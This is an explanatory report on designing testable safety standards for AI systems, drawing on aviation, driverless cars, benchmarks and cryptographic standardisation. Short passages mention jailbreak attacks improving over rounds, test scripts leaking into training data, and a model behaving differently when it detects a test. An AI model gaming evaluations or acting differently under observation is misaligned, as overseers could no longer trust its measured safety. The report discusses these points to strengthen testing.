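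The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, will not be covered before a second edition. Developers use it to train most large language models, so the first edition would not cover the bank's agent even if it were used in an aircraft.

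Without waiting for the standard, the FAA agreed on a way to certify a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network, the conditions it would work in, its training data and its test results. The function is only level D, since the pilot can ignore the advice, but the FAA did not relax any requirements for the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional methods up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs. It concludes that these methods are insufficient above that level.

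The two regulators disagree about what to examine. EASA wants "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer found and corrected errors in the data and training. The FAA worries that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on this process and too little on the finished model. It wants measurements of the model, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA's approach is probably more useful to an insurer, and an outsider could repeat more of it. But these measurements won't show that the training data left out a group of people unless the test data include that group.

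EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its replies by September. EASA has also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

### AMLAS on a pedestrian detector

The University of York's AMLAS method is free to read and divides the safety case for a machine-learning component into six stages. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, an emergency brake that works only in a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and all 34 pieces of evidence and argument that AMLAS calls for.

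The first stage connects the component to the dangers of the whole system. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar spots objects ahead, and a neural network decides from camera images whether each is a person. If SMIRK misses someone, that person may die, though the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, a crash may follow and the driver can do nothing about it. The team limited SMIRK to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

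In the second stage, the team turned this into requirements for the network. For example, the network had to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, whatever their pose, size or appearance. The team took the 93% figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guide, then checked in simulation that it was workable. The acceptable level of risk has to be set outside AMLAS, so a company can follow every stage and still start from a weak target.

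In the third stage, which covered data, the team simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with objects such as cones and cubes. It divided them into separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. Each set had different human figures, so the final test would show how the network handled figures that were not used in development. The simulator's catalogue had no girls and no female road workers.

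The network the team trained in the fourth stage tended to detect pedestrians where there were none. The team had anticipated this and added a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. In the fifth stage, engineers from another company, who had not helped build the model, tested it on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
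|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The safety cage cut false detections by more than 90% but made SMIRK miss nearly 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

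The detailed results are less reassuring. About 92% of the extra misses involved one figure, a male road worker. The training data contained no road workers, and the safety cage rejects whatever looks unfamiliar, so it most likely rejected him because of his work clothes. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK also ignores it in every later image. A separate requirement for each type of pedestrian would have drawn attention to the problem.

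For the last row of the table, the requirement as the team first wrote it allowed two or more misses in only 1% of runs, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An outsider can find this discrepancy only because the team published the whole safety case.

In the sixth stage, the team put the network into the complete braking system and tested it in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, though 25 successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in ten. It never braked for an object. Two scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, so the brakes had almost no time to work.

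Even this very limited system needed a large safety case, which does not cover rain, darkness or a second pedestrian. But the method worked as it should, because it produced specific claims that an outsider can check and dispute.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a single sensor gave false readings, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The software met its requirements, but the requirements and the hazard grade they were based on were wrong, so the crashes don't contradict DO-178C's good record.

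The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

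Boeing originally presented MCAS as a minor addition that would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the most it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but according to the inspector general, key certification engineers did not. Neither did the officials responsible for pilot training, who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

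Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which allowed it to rely on one sensor. For this grade, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and considered the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this test but did not tell the FAA.

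Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. A law passed that December gave the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf, and made it illegal to put undue pressure on them. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

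Delegation saved the FAA work on thousands of routine findings, and AI regulators will need something similar. The mistake was to let the manufacturer grade the hazard, change the system and decide that the grade still applied, without making sure that the right officials knew. An AI standard can guard against this by requiring the company to show its regulator the hazard grades and the assumptions about human reactions, and to resubmit them whenever the system is given more power. Raising the bank agent's refund limit from £50 to £500 should trigger a resubmission even if the model stays the same.

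### How much of this fits AI

The older methods fit AI fairly well when it has a narrow job. Engineers can specify where a driver-assistance system will operate, what counts as a correct output and what happens if it is wrong. They can do the same for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. These systems still need better data and different tests, but the manufacturer can start with a list of hazards and work from there to the evidence.

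Every step is harder with a general-purpose model. Its developer can't list all its uses, and the severity of an error depends on whether a customer is asking for a recipe or a drug dose. There is no agreed range of inputs from which to draw a representative test. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, also warn that standards tied to one design of AI may not stay useful for long. Drawing on lessons from banking, workplace safety and medical devices, they recommend that testing and re-approval depend on the level of risk and account for changes to the system.

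One reply is that nobody has to prove a model safe for everything. The bank can write a safety case for its own agent, used with its customers and payment system. It might claim that its hourly cap on refunds limits the cost of a fraud to £120,000, as long as staff stop the attack within a day. How the model works hardly matters for this claim. The cap is a few lines of ordinary code, which a laboratory could test as thoroughly as level A software. The weak point is the staff. The bank should test their reaction time in a drill and not just assume it, as Boeing did with pilots.

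Hawkins and colleagues similarly allow a company to set lower requirements for a learned component if an independent safeguard backs it up. However, both aviation regulators refuse to lower the requirements for a neural network just because it is part of a larger system.

This works well for refunds because the bank can limit the money, but it can't limit bad advice in the same way. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that there is no penalty for closing a savings account early, no simple code can recognise the mistake, so the bank has to go back to testing the model on a sample of questions. The bank also can't complete the AMLAS stages on data and training, because the model's developer holds that information.

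Carmakers have a partial solution in ISO 26262, which lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which car it will go into, as long as it states its assumptions about the car. The carmaker then checks that those assumptions hold. A model developer could likewise publish the tasks and languages it tested, the safeguards it assumes and the changes that would make its evidence invalid. The bank could use this information in its own safety case, although the list of assumptions for a model with so many uses would be long and probably incomplete.

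When each safety case covers only one deployment, some dangers are also left that nobody is responsible for. Many banks could each correctly show that a failure of their own agent would be tolerable, yet all be exposed to the same fault in a shared model. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that companies running critical infrastructure track such dependencies. A bank's safety case also would not cover a criminal who uses the same model to write malware. Only the developer can examine that risk across all uses, so the developer needs a separate safety case.

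## Writing requirements that can be checked and setting the pass mark

Every safety case depends on testable claims, but draft standards often contain untestable ones, such as "The system shall be robust." For the bank's agent, "robust" could mean that it understands callers on a bad line, gives the same answer when a customer rewords a question, copes with a slow payment system, or resists fraudsters. An agent could do well on one of these and badly on the rest, and two laboratories testing "robustness" might test different ones.

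*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) found that many methods for evaluating AI are too abstract to put into practice and lack concrete standards to assess against. Benchmarks are more concrete, but researchers at Princeton University told NIST that benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively, which is not enough to characterise how a system behaves. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmarks for language models, recommends defining the property to be measured, then measuring only that property.

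### The parts of a checkable clause

Suppose the drafters decide that by "robust" they mean the agent should not pay out wrongly when calls get difficult. They could rewrite the clause like this:

| Part | Requirement for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent pays no refund that the bank's written fee rules do not allow |
| Operating conditions | Calls in English from customers who have passed the identity check, with background noise on a third of calls and a slow payment system on a tenth |
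| Test method | An independent laboratory plays scripted calls to the release version, connected to a copy of the payment system |
| Sample | 4,750 calls, each with its own script, in the same mix as last year's refund calls; nobody who built the agent has seen the scripts |
| What counts as a failure | The agent sends a payment instruction that breaks the fee rules, even if it cancels the payment later |
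| Threshold | At most one failure, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence to keep | Recordings, scripts, payment logs, graders' verdicts, and the exact version of the model, instructions and settings |

Defining failure usually takes the most work, because graders will hear calls that the drafters never imagined. The agent might promise a refund and not pay it, or pay £12 to a customer who was owed £10. The clause must also cover calls that produce no result. If the line drops, the laboratory could repeat the call with a new script and report how many calls it repeated, so that the bank doesn't benefit from an agent that hangs up on awkward customers.

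An agent that refused every refund would pass this clause, so the standard needs a second one, perhaps requiring the agent to pay at least 97% of the refunds customers are owed. The industry consortium MLCommons found a similar problem in a pilot test with pictures, where some models appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood a dangerous request (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

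### Piloting the clause with two assessors

Kim and colleagues tried their assessment method on two real systems and interviewed six experts about it. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether a second team would have given the same systems the same scores. To find that out for the refund clause, the drafters can give two assessors the same 100 recorded calls and keep them apart. Suppose they get these results:

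| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 70 | 10 |
| First assessor fails | 10 | 10 |

The assessors agree on 80 calls out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them passes 80% of the calls. If they had given out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of calls and both failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68 calls by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

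kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Here the assessors agreed on only 12 more calls than expected by chance, out of a possible 32. Most of their agreement is on easy passes. When the first assessor fails a call, the second fails it only half the time, so a bank that disputed a failed call would have an even chance of getting a different verdict. If the pass mark allows one failure in 4,750 calls, that one verdict could decide whether the bank gets its certificate.

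The drafters should then read the 20 disputed calls and sort them by cause. Perhaps in 11 of them the agent promised a refund but didn't pay it, and in six it paid a goodwill refund, which the fee rules leave to the discretion of staff. In the other three, an assessor misheard the call. The drafters can rewrite the clause to put broken promises under a separate requirement and to make the bank list, before the test starts, the goodwill refunds it allows. For the three mishearings, they can leave the wording as it is and have a second person listen to every failed call.

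The assessors need 100 new calls for the second round, because they will remember the old ones. If both pass 76, both fail 18, and they disagree on six, with each passing three that the other fails, agreement is 94% and kappa is about 0.82.

When failures are rare, kappa can be low even though the assessors hardly ever disagree. If both assessors pass 97 calls, both fail one, and each fails one that the other passes, they agree on 98% of calls but kappa is only 0.49. A pilot should therefore include plenty of difficult calls, and the drafters should publish all four counts as well as kappa. With only a hundred calls, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.375 runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62. Two assessors can also agree because they share a misunderstanding. To catch this, the drafters can include some calls for which they have already settled the right verdict.

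### How many trials a pass mark needs

A threshold needs both a failure rate and a confidence level, and together they determine the size of the test. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the laboratory makes n large enough that an agent exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

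(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 calls without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The confidence level matters almost as much as the limit. Testing against a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 693 calls at 50% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%. Drafters can't assume that everyone means 95%. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, reports that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components.

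If the standard permits one failure, the chance of passing becomes the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so n ≈ 4.7 ÷ p

This makes the test longer but fairer to good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 calls has a 5% chance of passing each of the three tests below.

| Failures permitted | Calls needed | Chance of passing at 1 failure in 2,000 | Chance of passing at 1 failure in 10,000 |
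|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | Over 99% |

With no failures permitted, an agent ten times better than the limit still fails the test about a quarter of the time. Its owner will naturally want to try again, but repeated attempts can make a sound pass mark worthless. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A subtler mistake is to extend the test to 4,740 calls if there is one failure in the first 3,000, and pass the agent if there are no more. This raises that agent's chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The standard should fix the number of calls and permitted failures in advance, and require the laboratory to report every attempt.

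The limit itself should be based on the harm that failures cause, since the arithmetic doesn't provide it. With 20,000 refund requests a year and £30 per mistake, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 costs the bank £600 a year. If each scripted call costs £2 to run and grade, the test costs about £9,500, so the limit in the example clause is probably stricter than refunds need. The same limit makes more sense for advice on savings accounts. If 20,000 customers a year ask about penalties and a wrong answer costs each affected customer £300, then at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 20 customers lose £6,000 between them and may never find out why. If the drafter publishes this calculation with the limit, reviewers can dispute the £300 or the 20,000 instead of arguing about whether 1 in 1,000 feels safe.

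### One failure in a billion hours

By the same rule, showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years.

Two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, showed that testing alone cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini also found that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. Butler and Finelli considered whether several separately written programs could check one another. This would help if the programs failed independently, but demonstrating their independence would take just as much testing.

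A standard that sets a limit this low must therefore specify what other evidence is acceptable. For the bank, that could be a review of the code that enforces its refund cap.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

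Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its current rate of several million miles a week, it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. It carried passengers before it had the proof. In 2016, getting the proof before carrying passengers looked hopeless for any company.

This doesn't mean that Waymo has passed the test. The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It also warns against comparing its cars with the national average, since crash rates vary widely from place to place.

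The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are much more common. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

A count of three could be partly luck, but the 95% confidence interval only reaches about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, uses methods from peer-reviewed papers, and lets anyone download the data, so an insurer can repeat the calculation. Insurers also have some direct evidence from a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

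The definition of failure matters as much here as it does for refunds. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is. Waymo also had to adjust for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and that estimate may not hold in every city.

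The record covers surface streets in five areas, none with much snow, so it is weak evidence about freeways or a winter in Chicago. It also combines many versions of the software. Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A new release might be worse than the old ones, and this would take a long time to show in a record that already includes 271 million miles from earlier versions. Waymo itself uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and treats the crash figures as a check afterwards. A regulator could reasonably conclude from the record that Waymo's cars have so far injured far fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets, but could not assume the same of the next version.

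### Why AI tests give too much confidence

The bank's laboratory can run 3,000 scripted calls in a day, but this may not solve the problem of mileage because those calls usually provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

One reason is that the calls are rarely independent. Suppose the laboratory writes 100 scripts and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 29 too. A rough correction divides the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per script and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 calls count as about 194 independent ones, so a perfect score supports a limit of about 1 in 65, not 1 in 1,000. The safeguards Ghosh and colleagues list for benchmarks include stating the number of original prompts as well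 as the total, and a standard should require this too.

Real customers also differ from test scripts. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one in 5,000 ordinary requests, but one in 100 from customers with joint accounts. If joint accounts make up 2% of the test but 15% of real calls, the agent fails about once in 2,500 calls in the laboratory and about once in 600 at the bank. The laboratory can reduce this discrepancy by reporting results for each type of customer separately, so the bank can reweight them to match its own callers.

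The formula is almost irrelevant to deliberate attacks, because a gang that wants refunds doesn't choose its words at random. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by the testing company PRISM Eval in which the success rate of automated attack prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Attacks that worked on one model often did poorly on another, so a fixed list of known attacks is a weak test. A clause on fraud should instead specify how much effort testers put into attacking the agent. For example, it could give four experienced testers two weeks and full knowledge of the agent's instructions, and pass the agent only if they never extract more than £500. The laboratory can then report that the agent withstood that effort, but it can't report a failure rate.

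Test scripts can also leak into a model's training data. If the agent has a true failure rate of 1 in 500 but has learned the right responses to three-fifths of the scripts, the laboratory will measure about 1 in 1,250. Keeping the scripts secret helps, but it prevents outsiders from checking their quality. One compromise is to draw two sets of scripts at random from the same pool, publish one and keep the other secret. If the agent does much better on the public set, its developer has probably trained it on that set.

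Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects it is being tested. A script that is too tidy, or an account with no history, might reveal the test. More scripted calls won't fix this, since the model could recognise all of them. The bank can check for the problem by grading a random sample of real refunds each month against the same definition of failure. If the agent fails much more often with real customers than in the laboratory, the laboratory's figure is wrong, whatever the cause.

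### AILuminate: from test to grade to label

MLCommons argues that bodies such as ISO should set broad requirements and benchmark organisations should turn them into measurements. Its main attempt to do this for safety is AILuminate, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and finance. Two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI already cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples.

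The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Some are written as if by a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others as if by one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models, trained partly on human verdicts, then judges whether each response breaks the rules. For those verdicts, three people judged each response and the majority decided. The final score is the percentage of responses that break the rules.

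MLCommons converts this score into one of five grades. Four of the grades depend on a reference score. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
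| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as a good small model, which may not be safe enough for a bank. MLCommons also ran a version in which testers use known tricks to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* defines "Good" as breaking the rules in between 7.7% and 23.1% of responses, so a model could break them more than one time in five and still earn the grade. None of the 39 models did better than "Good" under attack, and 35 got a lower grade than they had without the attacks. A relative grade can also fall as small models improve, so an unchanged chatbot that was "Good" one year may be "Fair" the next. This encourages progress, but a regulator who needs a fixed minimum should use the percentage.

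The "Excellent" grade has a fixed limit of 0.1% bad responses, which the test is barely large enough to support. The limit allows 12 bad responses in 12,000, but a model with 12 could easily have a true rate of 0.16%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, MLCommons would have to allow no more than six. The grades for single hazards use only 1,000 prompts each, so even a perfect score supports no limit lower than 0.3%, assuming the prompts are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

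Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. MLCommons designed the judge to miss as few bad responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many good ones. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to affect the relative grades less, because the reference score contains the same error, but the error doesn't fully cancel out. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules 2% of the time and the reference model 4%, which earns the chatbot a "Very Good". If the judge also flags 3% of good responses, the scores become about 4.9% and 6.9%, and the chatbot drops to "Good". Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span more than one grade, so the published grade should show that margin.

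The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. If the reference score is 4%, a chatbot that breaks the rules 0.5% of the time on 11 hazards and 30% of the time on specialised advice averages about 3% and earns a "Good". The bank would care most about the 30%. AILuminate publishes a grade for each hazard, and a buyer should look at those grades first.

In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme that will turn the results into a risk label for non-specialists. Its backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. A label could help a small firm choose between chatbots, but it will give even less detail than a grade. Under AILuminate's rules, a developer who adds new instructions to a tested system must present the modified system as untested. The bank adds its own instructions, so it could not put the model's label on its agent. The test also covers only single questions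 and answers, none of them about refunds.

AILuminate is only partly open. Anyone could join the working group that designed it, and at launch MLCommons published a tenth of the practice prompts and the software that runs the test. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret. It also keeps the make-up of the judge secret, so that developers can't build a copy into their chatbots to get a perfect score. There are good reasons for both decisions, but outsiders can't check the judge, which is the part of the test that causes the most error. Ghosh and colleagues also list the lack of a public comment period among the benchmark's limitations.

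## How to run an open peer review of a safety standard

The refund clause for the bank's agent has a loophole because the agent fails only if it sends a payment instruction that breaks the fee rules. An agent that wrongly cancels a customer's next three monthly fees would pass, although the bank loses just as much money. Two assessors could agree on every verdict and still miss the loophole, because comparing their verdicts only tests whether they read the clause the same way. To find it, someone has to try to design an agent that passes and still does harm.

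Draft standards seldom get a reviewer who deliberately looks for ways they could fail. In a committee, members negotiate until nobody sustains an objection, and in a public comment period anyone can write in. Both are useful, but they catch different errors than such a reviewer would.

| Kind of scrutiny | Errors it usually catches | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Committee consensus | Conflicts with other standards, and clauses that an industry cannot follow | Weak clauses that suit everyone present, and flaws outside the members' expertise |
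| Public comment | Unclear wording, and users or settings that the committee forgot | Flaws that take weeks of unpaid work to find |
| Expert attack | Loopholes, tests that a developer can game, and arguments that don't hold | Excessive cost, unfair burdens, and dangers that nobody thought to look for |

Cryptography provides the best evidence of what each is worth, because NIST has produced standards there both through committees and through open competitions.

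### Dual_EC_DRBG: a flaw the committee knew about

Encryption needs secret keys that nobody can guess, so software uses a generator of unpredictable numbers to make them. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which advises NIST on its standards but also intercepts and decodes communications.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step it multiplies Q by a secret number s and releases most of the result as output, then multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have arranged them so that P = eQ for some number e that only they know. They could then take an output, sQ, multiply it by e to get sP, and predict everything the generator does next. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536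 possibilities to try. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, demonstrated this publicly in 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*.

Some of the people writing the standard already knew about the problem. Somebody had raised it by 2005 in X9, the banking standards committee where work on the standard began. Kelsey said in a 2013 NIST presentation, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that it "didn't seem like a real threat" and that at least one company had already built a product using the NSA's points. The committee kept those points and allowed companies to generate their own, but as far as NIST knows, none did.

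NIST later asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to find out what had gone wrong. In VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten explains that successful committees rely on compromise, and will often accept a proposal with a single strong-willed backer if it "seems harmless". NIST had no specialist in these curves on staff, so it deferred to the NSA. In 2006 researchers also showed that the generator's output was measurably biased. NIST agreed with the NSA that this didn't need fixing, although the fix would also have closed the back door.

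X9 did not make its drafts public, which Kelsey says made it hard to get comments from academics. But NIST kept the generator even after the security writer Bruce Schneier publicly raised the problem in 2007, replying that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. A NIST employee later told Felten's panel that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013, after news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks, and withdrew it in 2014. Felten thinks it highly likely that the NSA built in a back door.

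VCAT recommended that NIST document its decisions openly, hold open competitions where appropriate, hire more experts and involve more outsiders. It also said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments after the review.

### Rainbow and SIKE: flaws that took years to find

In December 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to propose methods that would withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. It received 82 candidates, accepted 69, and posted them online for anyone to attack. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST cut the field to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, then chose four to standardise in July 2022.

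The first attacks came within days. By the end of 2017, outsiders had attacked eight of the 69, according to *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020). By the end of the first round, about a year later, they had broken 20, according to *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023).

Rainbow, a digital signature method proposed in 2005, lasted much longer and became one of seven finalists. Research into attacks on it had slowed after 2008 and picked up again only when Rainbow entered the competition. In 2022, Beullens showed in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* how to recover a secret key for the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours. Each attempt takes about three and a half hours and works roughly one time in 15. Beullens estimated that breaking the smallest version in the final would take 256 times as much work, or about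 a year and a half on the same laptop, which is far too little for a secure signature.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, dated from 2011 and advanced to the competition's fourth round on 5 July 2022. Two researchers in Belgium broke it before the end of that month. Their program took about 62 minutes on a single processor core to break the smallest official version, according to a forum post by Doge Protocol (2022), *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, by Castryck and Decru, reports a time of about ten minutes after improvements to the software. The attack relies on a theorem published in 1997, so the mathematics was available throughout the review.

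As NIST hoped, the competition exposed these flaws before NIST had standardised either method. But it also shows that a design's survival so far is weak evidence that it is secure. Bernstein calculated that by late 2023 cryptographers had broken 48% of the 69 candidates, 25% of those still unbroken after the first round, and 36% of those NIST had picked for the second. "Broken" here means that an attack on the smallest version is known to be easier than guessing a standard 128-bit key, even if nobody could yet carry it out. NIST's choices may have done worse than the unbroken candidates as a whole partly because researchers concentrated on them. Bernstein, who had candidates in the competition and has criticised NIST's handling of it, also points out that any process that rejects broken candidates will appear to have chosen only secure ones on the day it chooses.

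In the competition, a single outsider with a working attack could get a candidate rejected, while the objectors to Dual_EC_DRBG had to persuade people who had already decided to keep it. These cases don't prove that competitions work better than committees. Bernstein found no quantitative study comparing the two, and the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG may well have been deliberate, whereas those in Rainbow and SIKE were unintentional.

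### What counts as breaking a safety standard

Cryptographers can settle most arguments by publishing a program that recovers the key. A safety standard has no such signal unless its drafters create one, which they can do by announcing beforehand that any of the following will count as a break:

- a system that meets every requirement and still causes the harm the standard is supposed to prevent
- a safe system that fails
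- two competent assessors who reach different verdicts on the same evidence
- a way for a developer to pass the test without making the system any safer

The agent that cancels fees is an example of the first kind of break. A reviewer could show it with one recorded call and the bank's account records, and the drafters could fix it by counting every change to a customer's balance or future charges.

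Open review can therefore bring some of the same benefit to a safety standard's clauses about measurable behaviour, but much less to its judgements. No attack can show whether one wrongful refund in 1,000 is acceptable, or whether a small bank should have to pay for the test. Reviewers also can't show that certified agents cause fewer losses, which takes years of claims data. Cryptographers build their reputations by breaking famous designs, but breaking a clause on refunds brings little recognition, so the drafters will probably have to pay reviewers.

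### A procedure, step by step

Drafters should publish each requirement with the harm it addresses, the evidence for any limit it sets and the alternatives they rejected. The main choice is when to publish, and it is best to publish both an early outline and a complete draft. The outline lets outsiders change the scope before the drafters become attached to it, but gives them little detail to criticize. Reviewers can test a complete draft, but by then people resist large changes.

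NIST is trying this with its "zero drafts", preliminary AI standards that it writes with public input and then offers to a standards body. NIST started the project in March 2025 because people kept telling it that AI standards take too long and involve too few kinds of expertise. It selected two of four proposed topics, documentation and testing. NIST's *Extended Outline Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI* (2025) puts notes to reviewers beside the text they concern. NIST released a full draft in July 2026 and allowed about seven weeks for comments, which become part of the public record. Its published steps do not include a written reply to each comment.

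The draft on testing will offer a general framework without focusing on particular test methods, so its flaws will be harder for reviewers to find. NIST expects both texts to change after it hands them to the standards body, which should then publish a comparison with NIST's version and explain the differences. Dual_EC_DRBG also passed between organisations, from X9 to NIST, and Felten thinks NIST took too much of X9's text for granted.

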